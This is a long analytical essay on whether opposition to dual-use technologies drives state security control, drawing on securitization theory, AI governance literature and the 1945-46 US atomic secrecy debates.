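# When public opposition pushes a dual-use technology into state security control

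## What counts as opposition, and what counts as security control

Opponents of a dangerous technology usually want governments to ban it, slow it down or keep it out of the wrong hands. Sometimes the state takes it over instead. Officials make the research secret, move it to a military site or fold it into a government programme, and the work continues out of its critics' sight. Other technologies met strong opposition but ended up under an ordinary civilian regulator or no particular authority. Nuclear physics, cryptography, rockets and biology include examples of both outcomes, and either is possible for artificial intelligence (AI).

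Some writers believe that warnings can help bring about the takeover. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to a widely read essay predicting a national AI project, draws on Nathan Sears's 2023 argument that national defence repeatedly took priority over warnings on behalf of humanity during the twentieth century. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, suspects that AI safety advocates have a motive to invite the security services in, because an administration that does not want to regulate a commercial product might still want a strategic asset to be safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and accuses AI companies and safety organizations of using talk of arms races and existential risk to speed up military adoption.

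A rival explanation for state control is the technology's military value. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), governments have asserted authority over the national-security applications of every dual-use technology that materially changed the balance of state power, whoever invented it. If military value explains every case, protest happens at around the same time as takeover but doesn't cause it.

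Disputes over AI concern frontier labs, model weights and data centers. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Data centers are the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run models.

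### Dual-use technology

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, traces two senses of "dual-use" through official definitions. The European Commission applies the term to items with both civil and military uses, and US export rules are similar. A 2004 report of the US National Academy of Sciences focused on the user rather than the item: the same biological techniques can be used for human betterment or bioterrorism. Analysts at the University of Maryland widened the term further to include well-meant research that causes harm by accident.

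The two senses overlap less than one might expect. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* gives the example of Australian researchers who inadvertently created a mousepox virus that was 100 percent lethal. A human poxvirus like that might suit an apocalyptic cult, but an army would have little use for a weapon it could not control after release. Conversely, a drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use and no obvious victim. Here, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and seriously harmful ones. The difference still matters for policy. National Academies reports in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls, the standard tool for civil-military goods, as a way to govern dual-use research in the life sciences.

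### Three kinds of opposition

Expert warnings are letters, testimony or published papers in which people who understand a technology tell officials or the public that it is dangerous. Lawful opposition includes demonstrations, strikes, lawsuits and local vetoes, such as a town refusing a building permit. Sabotage, threats and violence are a third kind of opposition. One movement can include all three, so the labels apply to acts rather than people.

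These kinds of opposition need separating because each gives officials something different to act on. An expert's warning also tells them how powerful the technology is. When a physicist says a device could destroy a city, generals learn that it could be a weapon. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026. In its account, a company that calls its own product too dangerous for an ordinary launch has already accepted the main premise of state control. Lawsuits and vetoes don't show that a technology is powerful, but they delay the work and make it more expensive, so a government that wants it done may look for a site where nobody can sue or veto it. Arson gives the police a crime to investigate and a building to guard, and they can do both without judging the technology's military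 value.

Officials do not always distinguish between kinds of opposition. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* reports that US law enforcement monitored local opposition to data centers as a potential national security threat in 2026, a year when there was also violence against AI targets. A summary in OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) calls such surveillance the securitization of AI criticism, which roughly means that the authorities treat criticism as a security threat rather than as politics. A historian who groups permit objections with arson cannot tell which of them prompted the government to act.

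### Three forms of security control

State security control means that defence, intelligence or police bodies control a technology or set the rules under which others control it. It takes three forms, and each can occur without the others.

Classification makes information about a technology secret by law, allowing only people with security clearance to see it. President Obama's executive order, published in the White House's *21st Century Government*, defines this formal power narrowly. An authorized official must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall within a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

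The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers some privately owned ideas that would seem to fall outside these rules. It lets federal agencies ask the patent office to block a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 such orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Of the 356 new orders that year, 94 were of the type for classified content and 145 were of a milder type tied to export control. Some orders bind private inventors with no government contract: 43 in 2018, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation considers that group constitutionally suspect. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls the legal basis for keeping private information secret "very vulnerable". The orders impose secrecy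 without putting the military in charge of the work or bringing the field into a single agency programme.

Militarization moves a technology's funding, sites, purposes or direction to the armed forces or intelligence services. It can be partial and public. Leicht cites a US defence contract won by the company Scale AI as a limited case of security cooperation. Military money went to one firm, while the AI industry around it stayed commercial and competitive.

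Centralization brings decisions about a technology under one state authority or one state-directed programme. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the Apollo Moon landings as a single state programme and broadcast them on television. Apollo was therefore centralized without secrecy or military command, and it falls outside security control because no security body set its rules. The Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, is harder to classify. It was also a civilian body, but it took over the wartime bomb plants, laboratories and staff, as the trade publication OODA Loop recounts, and it put weapons ahead of electricity. A civilian agency may still exercise security control if its staff work under security rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes folding private AI projects into a US-led public-private partnership, which would reduce the number of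 frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. That would be centralization, but whether it would also be security control depends on who would set the project's security rules.

### Regulation, export control and nationalization

Under civilian regulation, an agency licenses, inspects and fines companies under published rules, and the companies can challenge it in court. The danger being regulated may be the same one that worries military officials. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical organizations and media, found two ways of talking about AI: naming adversaries and justifying extraordinary measures, or treating AI as a risk, which leads to prevention within normal regulation.

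Export control restricts what crosses a border. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarizes the European Union's rules: an exporter of listed goods such as lasers, computers or nuclear equipment needs an authorization, must name the end-user and the end-use when known, and must keep records for five years. The exporter still owns the goods and runs the laboratory, but the restrictions can be severe. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US government could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop a company from moving model weights abroad. Neither step needs congressional approval, whereas nationalization would.

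Nationalization transfers ownership to the state. The Cairo Review treats this as one extreme and suggests asking instead who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. In soft nationalization, the state gains authority over companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in stages in the United States. Companies would first report to the government and submit models for testing. Later they would need permission for certain releases, and eventually they would run classified development work in secure facilities and give the state priority in the use of chips and power. Submitting a test report to a civilian standards office is regulation, but classified development under defence rules counts as security control even if the company's ownership never changes.

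### Oversight

Whether any of this makes a technology safer depends partly on who can check the people in charge. Oversight is the ability of people independent of a project to learn what it does, judge it, stop it and have errors corrected. This definition adapts Bovens's account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. These can include a veto, which lets the forum block or amend a decision. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into much the same steps. Bovens argues that openness alone is not accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone to scrutinize it.

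The ability to find an error and the power to correct it often belong to different people or institutions. Many audit offices can expose mismanagement but must leave it to parliament to force a change. A judge may have the power to halt a project whose engineering she cannot assess. Obama's classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, and it protects people who challenge a wrong marking from retribution. But only authorized holders of the information can bring a challenge, so a scientist without authorized access who suspects an error cannot do so. Leicht adds that a government can dismiss dissenting experts by saying that they do not know what the secret systems can do.

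Private ownership does not guarantee more openness. A frontier lab that publishes nothing about a model gives outsiders little more to judge than a military laboratory would, so each arrangement has to be checked against all four abilities.

### When opposition "pushes"

Saying that opposition pushed a technology into security control means that without the opposition, control would have come later, in a different or weaker form, or not at all. Dates cannot establish this. The political scientist James Mahoney, in an abstract reproduced by BetterEvaluation, divides the work into showing that an initial event occurred, that the outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. The last step is the difficult one, and Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence by how much it can contribute. A hypothesis that fails a "hoop" test is eliminated, while one that passes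 remains possible. "Smoking-gun" evidence confirms a hypothesis, but its absence does not eliminate one. "Straws in the wind" slightly strengthen or weaken a hypothesis. A "doubly decisive" test, which is rare in social science, confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

Five questions put this into a form that fits every case:

1. Did control follow the opposition?
2. Do officials' records name the opposition as a reason?
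3. Had the state sought the same control earlier?
4. Did similar technologies without opposition get the same control?
5. Was the opposition a cause or a pretext?

Control that came before the protest cannot be its result. If the control came later, the strongest evidence that protest caused it would be a record of officials giving protest as their reason, especially in a private memorandum, since officials choose the reasons in their speeches for effect. Records that don't mention protest are weaker evidence against it. For example, the White House justified its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by the security implications of AI capabilities, which counts somewhat against protest as the motive but does not rule it out. An earlier request for the same control suggests that the state wanted it without public pressure.

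Comparison with unopposed technologies tests the claim that military value alone leads to state control. Leicht points to phones, computers and the internet, which have great strategic importance but stayed mostly in private hands. A defender of *The End of the Foundation Model Era* can answer that its claim concerns only national-security applications, which governments do control. But the claim then cannot explain why a state sometimes takes over the civilian research as well.

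Opposition is a pretext when officials wanted control for another reason and used the opposition to justify it. Opposition can be both a pretext and a cause. In a 2019 addendum, Collier follows Sherry Zaks in noting that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. If a ministry would have lost a vote without the pretext, the opposition helped cause the control even though it supplied none of the motive.

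An invented case illustrates these questions. Private firms develop swarms of crop-spraying drones. Chemists publish a letter warning that the swarms could spread nerve gas. A year later farmers win a court order against night flights, and the following spring someone burns down a hangar. That summer the government classifies the steering software and moves all test flights to an army range.

State control came after all three kinds of opposition, so timing alone can't rule out any of them as a cause. In its minutes, the cabinet gave the fire as the reason for the move to the army range, and a foreign army's purchase of similar drones as the reason for the secrecy. The minutes do not mention the chemists or the farmers. The army had asked for secrecy a year before the chemists wrote, but had never asked for the move to the range. Nobody had opposed the cargo drones that used the same software,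 but they became secret in the same month, though they kept flying from civilian airfields.

On this evidence, the arson caused the test flights to move to the army range, but the secrecy would have come anyway. If the defence minister then told parliament that the fire had made secrecy necessary, she was using it as a pretext. But if parliament had rejected the army's earlier request and accepted the new one only because of the fire, the arsonist would share responsibility for the secrecy as well as the move. The cargo drones would also no longer be a clean comparison, because the same vote covered them too.

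## Securitization theory and how to detect securitization

In one version of the invented drone story, parliament rejected the army's request for secrecy, then granted it after a fire. Securitization theory studies such changes of mind. Its researchers ask who persuaded whom that survival was at stake, and what the audience then allowed. The theory suits disputes over technology because critics and generals often use the same words, such as "danger" and "survival", to ask for opposite things.

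### From a claim to an exceptional measure

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, most issues that reach a government stay in ordinary politics, where parties bargain and ministers weigh competing goods. An issue leaves ordinary politics when someone convinces others that it is a matter of survival, and so can't be delayed or traded against other goals.

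Securitization starts with a securitizing actor, usually a minister, general or party leader but sometimes a scientist or a campaign group. This actor names a referent object, which is whatever needs protecting, and an existential threat to it. The actor also asks for exceptional measures that the normal rules would forbid or delay, such as secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial. Together these steps make up a securitizing move, which succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only enough acceptance for leaders to be able to justify emergency measures, whether or not they take any. An audience may therefore agree that a technology threatens its survival years before any agency takes the technology over.

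Securitization theory uses "existential" loosely. Wertman and Kaunert (2023), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, call it a kind of code name for a threat severe enough to endanger the foundations of the existing order. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, proposes asking whether a development could "alter the premises for all other questions". A state that has lost its sovereignty can no longer decide its own health policy, for example, so a government can claim that a threat to sovereignty takes priority.

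Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like placing a bet or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver writes that power holders can always try to securitize an issue in order to control it, and that anyone who presses unwanted fundamental change on a ruling elite faces an opponent who can rewrite the rules at any time. A movement against a technology that the state wants faces such an opponent.

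Wæver doubted that more security is always better, because the word "security" still evokes defence and gives the state a leading role, whatever the speaker intends. Many of his contemporaries assumed it was, and hoped to extend the word to poverty, migration and the environment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) adds the Copenhagen School's worry about escalation. When one state arms itself for protection, others can't tell whether it means to attack, and all of them end up less safe.

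The Copenhagen School tends to prefer desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining, law or commerce. Others, such as Rita Floyd, think securitization can sometimes be justified. An issue can be desecuritized while the danger remains and the state stays involved. For example, a government that lifts secrecy from a technology and hands it to a civilian licensing office has desecuritized it, even if the licence is hard to get. Signs of desecuritization include courts hearing challenges again and officials weighing drawbacks they had earlier refused to discuss.

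### The audience, the paperwork and the real danger

The audience is the least developed part of the theory, and Wertman and Kaunert put it first among the elements that still need work. This is partly because Wæver wrote in his essay that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which leaves no audience to persuade. The 1998 book made the audience's acceptance essential but did not settle who has to accept or how a researcher would know that they had.

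Later writers tried to fix this. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq makes the audience central and adds that speakers and their circumstances depend on each other. A minister who warns of sabotage needs fewer arguments a week after a bombing than in a quiet year. *Social Securitization Theory*, a dissertation that draws on 32 empirical studies, focuses on the people outside the policymaking core who authorize security measures and make them legitimate. A measure can have authorization or legitimacy without the other, as when a legislature passes a secrecy law that most voters never hear about, or when voters applaud a crackdown that no statute allows.

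In disputes over technology, a workable way to identify the audience is to ask whose consent the measure needs. A new secrecy statute needs the legislature's consent. Classifying a government document as secret needs only an official with the right authority, who may persuade nobody outside the agency. If the government wants a company to hand over a product voluntarily, the company's executives are the audience. Historians can then look for evidence of acceptance, such as a vote, a contract or a budget line. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), a paper about the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, describes American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether those efforts will succeed is still open and depends on European firms, publics and policymakers, some of whom have good commercial reasons to disagree.

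Other critics object to the theory's emphasis on speech. A secret programme has no public audience, and much security work is paperwork. Croft's *European non-traditional security theory* places Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans beside the Copenhagen School among Europe's prominent security theorists. Both belong to the Paris School, which studies what security professionals do from day to day. It holds that police forces and ministries can turn an issue into a security matter through databases, surveillance and routine checks, without anyone declaring an emergency. The US invention secrecy orders fit this description well, since a new order is rarely accompanied by a speech about national survival.

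Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued that when a threat recurs, states build permanent institutions to deal with it, and officials no longer have to make the case each time. For an order issued under a statute, the persuading took place when the legislature passed the law. Their argument doesn't cover practices that developed without a statute. Balzacq takes a broader approach, giving weight to what he calls the *dispositif*, roughly the whole apparatus of rules, offices and instruments that steers what people do. His volume uses process tracing and ethnographic research alongside textual analysis. For technology, that means reading clearance rules, procurement records and budgets as well as speeches.

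The hardest objection is that the theory leaves out whether the danger is real, since a bomb can destroy a city whatever anyone calls it. Wæver's response, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, is that "securityness" is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". He wants to explain why governments meet one danger with soldiers and another with inspectors when both may kill. He also does not think words alone are enough. The 1998 book grants that securitizing an issue is easier for a speaker who can point to tanks on the border, and an article at E-International Relations likewise warns against assuming that everything is easy to securitize.

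This seems right as a description of politics, but a researcher who ignores how powerful a technology is can't tell whether a warning caused military control or only coincided with it. Researchers can use securitization theory to identify the actors and their claims, but not to answer the causal questions set out earlier.

### What officials think they are protecting

"The government has securitized AI" could mean that officials consider AI dangerous, consider it precious, or consider its critics dangerous, and the measures differ in each case.

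| | Threat that officials name | What they want to protect | Measures that tend to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as threat | The technology itself, its misuse or an accident | The public, the nation or humanity | Bans, licences, limits on research, treaties |
| Technology as asset | A rival state, spies or thieves | The technology and the national lead in it | Secrecy, guarded sites, state funding, export limits |
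| Opponents as threat | Saboteurs, protesters or critics | Laboratories, staff and construction sites | Surveillance, prosecution, closed sites |

Most opponents of a technology ask for something in the top row. The fear is that they will get something from the lower two.

The measures in the last column overlap, so they are weak evidence of what officials had in mind. A rule that AI companies must guard their model weights could come from any of the three rows. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a US rule meant to stop China from copying the weights would also make it harder for malicious groups without state backing to get dangerous models. To tell the motives apart, we need cases where they conflict. Suppose engineers discover that a new model is hard to control while a foreign competitor is six months behind. Officials who see the model as the threat will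 want to stop and fix it, while those who see it as an asset have a reason to keep going and may classify the engineers' report so that the competitor doesn't learn of the problem.

Once a government regards a laboratory as a national asset, it may also come to see people who block the laboratory's power supply as a danger to the nation, even if a year earlier it would have treated their opposition as an ordinary planning dispute. But the police can treat opponents as a security problem without the state taking over the technology. For example, US law enforcement's monitoring of data center opponents in 2026 did not by itself put any AI company under state control.

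### Warnings on behalf of humanity

Scientists who warn about a technology often claim to speak for everyone. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, use the term macrosecuritization for securitizing moves on this larger scale and restate the Copenhagen School's reasons for expecting them to struggle. Security politics is most active at a middle level, where states and similar groups face one another. These groups can easily cast each other as threats, but someone speaking for humanity has trouble finding an audience. Wæver argued more bluntly in his earlier essay that the concept of security refers to the state and that no comparable tradition exists for anyone else.

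This helps explain how listeners can draw aSpeaker's warning toward a conclusion the speaker didn't intend. Imagine a physicist who tells a cabinet that a new weapon could end civilization and that all governments should give it up together. The ministers learn that the weapon would work and would be decisive. But they answer to one country, have no world government to refer the matter to, and can't be sure that their rivals would give the weapon up. So they believe her about the physics but focus on protecting their own nation rather than humanity. They now see the threat as a rival who might build the weapon first, and her testimony becomes a reason to build it quickly, which she opposes.

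The same substitution is possible with AI warnings. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* classifies it as a macrosecuritizing text, with humanity as the referent object. Nuclear war is an awkward comparison for a text meant to protect humanity, because governments have responded to it with both treaties and thousands of warheads. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* also described AI as enormously powerful, but its referent object was the "free world" and the main threat was China. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence. People who agree about the technology's power can therefore disagree about who is in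 danger, though this sequence doesn't show that the 2023 statement influenced the essay or the recommendation.

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation about this conflict. According to his summary, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he wanted to know why states keep failing to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, which he called macrosecuritization failure. He argued that great powers are influenced by two competing narratives, one about humanity and one about the nation. They may be able to agree on joint action if the first prevails, but if the second does, they fear "the Other" more than the existential threat, and each puts its own power first.

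Sears proposed that three conditions decide which narrative wins: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the strength of domestic interest groups trying to persuade the state, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threats. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–72, and AI from 2014 onwards.

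With only three cases, and the AI case not yet finished, it would be hard to say which of the theory's three explanatory conditions mattered most. Part of the argument is also true by definition, because Sears counts an episode as a failure only when states do too little to remove the danger. The substantive claim is that national rivalry is why they do too little. That claim does not imply that the warnings produced the rivalry, since advocates of a national weapons programme might have won the argument even if no scientist had spoken up for humanity.

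Other writers explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations scattered and ad hoc. They focus instead on time, since calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time may run out. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* builds on Sears but stresses delay. When the first nuclear weapons appeared, there was no consensus that they endangered everybody. By the time most people recognized the danger, institutions had formed around the weapons and made them hard to remove. The yearly chance of disaster may also look small enough for each government to leave the problem to the next one. On this view, leaders might have delayed acting even if they fully understood that the warning concerned all of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure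 to establish existential security*, stays closer to Sears and argues that the strategic culture of rival great powers has obscured the case for humanity's security.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that success would be as welcome as Sears supposed. They expect that a global security elite, working within the existing hierarchy of states, would decide what humanity needs. They also suspect that using the word "security" would bring in the practices of national security. They object to treating distant, uncertain risks as looming threats, because emergency measures against a mere possibility have no obvious stopping point. Their chief example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.

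Presenting a technology as a threat to the nation is not always worse than presenting it as a threat to humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a government that fears AI-designed biological weapons as a danger to its own citizens. That government might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make foreigners safer too. A national framing becomes dangerous when the government names a rival country as the threat instead of the technology, because the steps each country takes to protect itself then endanger the other.

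### Twenty-five American texts about AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells (2025), shows one way to look for these framings. The authors marked passages in their twenty-five texts with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", drawn partly from securitization theory and partly from a first reading of the texts. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often pairs of codes appeared together.

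The threat language described earlier is urgent and can justify secrecy, while the risk language supports monitoring and safety margins. The paper calls both securitization. Under the stricter Copenhagen definition, the risk language hardly qualifies, since it involves no emergency and often no exceptional measure. Corry calls it "riskification", which distinguishes it from securitization.

Some of the pair counts are striking:

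| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |

Passages about the military mention adversaries but never catastrophe, and passages about regulation show nearly the opposite pattern. If this held more widely, it would suggest that fear of a rival and fear of the technology lead people towards different remedies, as the table of framings above would predict. A researcher who searched only for the words "risk" and "threat" would misread many of the military passages, because "militarization" appears with "risk" more than twice as often as with "threat". The word "control" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to a government controlling AI or to humans losing control of it.

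Individual documents differ sharply. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" makes up 20.32 percent of the codings and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which refers to China 696 times, the figures are 3.34 and 10.67 percent. The paper attributes the contrast mainly to the institutions' different concerns, which are enemies for a security commission and rules for a White House policy office. The threat texts also cluster in Donald Trump's first term, but the paper finds the evidence that the president's party matters inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, leans towards risk language.

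There are two good reasons not to rely on the numbers. The authors chose government documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so the documents were likely to contain security language. The finding that only two of the twenty-five texts were ordinary politics therefore reflects the selection rather than how the US government treats AI in general. The documents also vary enormously in length, so a long commission report can dominate a pooled count to which a one-sentence statement adds almost nothing. The eighteen pairings of "militarization" with "adversary" may come from very few texts.

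Another difficulty is that the coding can pick up a document's subject matter as well as alarm. "Militarization" accounts for 43.7 percent of the codings in the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, but an analyst explaining military AI to Congress will mention the military often, whether or not she is alarmed. The article also reports no test of whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes.

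The study is good evidence that both languages existed in prominent American texts and that, in this sample, they came with different remedies. It can't show which was more common in the country or whether either was becoming more common. It also didn't measure how audiences received the texts, so it found securitizing moves but can't show whether any succeeded. None of the codes in its published tables is specific to protesters or other opponents of AI, so it would have missed the framing in the bottom row of the table of framings. The study favors risk management over threat language and favors moving AI into ordinary politics over time. This position is reasonable, but it is based more on a reading of securitization theory than on the counts.

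### Securitization from above in China

Securitization can begin within the government, without outsiders first raising the alarm. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied official Chinese statements and concluded that the central government was itself turning AI into a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng traces the appeal of security language to old anxieties about technology and the regime's concern for its own security, with great-power tension adding to both.

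Persuasion runs in the opposite direction from the physicist's story. Beijing is the securitizing actor, and its audience is the people whose work it needs. An authoritarian government can order a provincial office to support AI, but it still benefits if officials and engineers believe the effort matters. This is mainly the second of the three framings, which presents AI as something the nation must have. Public opposition to AI plays no part in Zeng's explanation.

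This single case shows that a state can securitize a technology without critics to provoke it, but not whether critics speed up the process where they exist. Official security language is also not the same as actual control of laboratories. Zeng suspects that the campaign may defeat its own purpose. The security language helps convince people at home, but it pushes policy in an inward-looking, nationalist direction that could seriously damage the AI industry Beijing is trying to build.

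## Nuclear weapons: the scientists' campaign of 1945–46 and the secrecy law that followed

Physicists in America began keeping secrets about nuclear fission before the government told them to. Jonathan Hunt makes this point in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*. He says scientists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had both fled fascist Europe, started atomic censorship but quickly lost control of it.

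Two letters reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* show how far officials took secrecy during the war. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, wrote that if a bomb came within reach it might be wise to put "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge under government control. In March President Roosevelt authorized what became the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, and demanded "absolute secrecy". The project's leaders also hid it from Congress, reasoning that the Germans probably couldn't stop the project if they learned of it, but Congress could by cutting its funding.

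The physicists who began a public campaign in the autumn of 1945 were opposing security control that already existed. Their warnings can't have created it, but they may have prolonged it or made it stricter.

### The Army's bill and the scientists' revolt

In the last weeks of the war, military lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill for the peacetime control of atomic energy, with help from Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that on October 3, 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified that a commission with sweeping powers was necessary because only government control could prevent misuse.

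Some leading physicists accepted the bill. Time's *International* reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it halfheartedly but insisted that total control should not be the "pattern for the future". Many scientists at the project's other sites were angrier. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They sent many protests to the House Military Affairs Committee, which began overhauling the bill.

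The protesting scientists founded the group that became the Federation of American Scientists, which now counts invention secrecy orders. *A peril and a hope*, Smith's (1965) history of the movement, lists their main warnings: no country could monopolize the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilization. These warnings were as alarming as anything the generals told Congress, but the scientists drew the opposite conclusion about secrecy, saying there was "no secret to be kept". *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains their argument that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, so secrecy would delay them only briefly and would do serious harm to American research. The scientists wanted international control instead. In securitization theory's terms, they made a macrosecuritizing move about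 the weapon and asked for the science to be desecuritized.

The campaign worked within months. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator looking for an issue, took up the scientists' cause, and Truman withdrew his support for the Army's bill. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) reports that Congress and the president rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed particularly hard. On December 20 McMahon introduced a substitute that promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" with related technical information (quoted in Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Groves objected to its weak security provisions, its small role for the military and its plan to put the weapons in civilian custody.

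### A spy scandal and a different law

In February 1946 the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, had exposed a spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that Groves leaked the story himself. Groves was not especially worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. That month the diplomat George Kennan also sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that the Soviet Union saw itself in permanent conflict with the West.

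McMahon's committee rewrote his bill in April, giving the military an official role alongside the new commission and adding a severe secrecy clause. The House then required FBI investigations of employees with access to secret data and raised the maximum penalty for misusing that data to death or life imprisonment. Truman signed the bill on August 1.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
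|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Sweeping powers, with Army backing | Full-time civilian members | Five full-time civilian members |
| Military influence | Too large, according to critics | Too small, according to Groves | A liaison committee that can appeal to the president |
| Information | The commission sets secrecy rules, as the Army and Navy do | Wide release | Secret unless the commission releases it |

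The scientists won the argument for civilian control. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission the bombs, the fissionable material and the wartime plants. The commission had to keep the Military Liaison Committee informed of anything the committee thought had a military application. The committee could not give the commission orders, but if it objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the navy could take the matter to the president, who had the last word. Even so, the law made every civilian aim subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security.

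The scientists lost on information policy. The bill's programme for "free dissemination" became a programme for "control", and the section called "Dissemination of Information" was replaced by one called "Control of Information". The new section still directed the commission to encourage the exchange of ideas on which science depends, but it barred any exchange with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. McMahon defended the contradictions, saying that the need to find a policy between two extremes would produce rational discussion, a view Wellerstein finds naive.

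The scientists hardly fought the changes. Wellerstein explains that their movement had lost momentum by April and that they mainly wanted a law that didn't put the military in charge. Critics who thought the bill too secretive still published objections, but few legislators agreed with them by the time of the vote.

International control failed as well. In March a State Department committee advised by Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations body control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it. The proposal relied on monitoring materials rather than on secrecy. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, under which the United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved it wasn't building any. The Soviets wanted American disarmament first and no international inspectors. By September Baruch had told Truman that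 no agreement was in sight.

Historians disagree about whether the plan ever had a chance. Wellerstein thinks no workable system was possible. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two other reviewers in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, say he assumes this without really examining it. They argue that the attempt to keep the bomb secret helped worsen relations with Moscow. Rindzevičiūtė doubts that Stalin would have accepted controls in any case.

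### Restricted data and information that is "born secret"

The 1946 law created a category called restricted data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish.

A fact about bomb design is secret from the moment somebody discovers it until the government releases it, so lawyers and historians call such information "born secret". Ordinary classification, by contrast, starts with an official's decision. Under the secrecy law, a court could impose death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Someone who merely had reason to believe that a disclosure would help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years.

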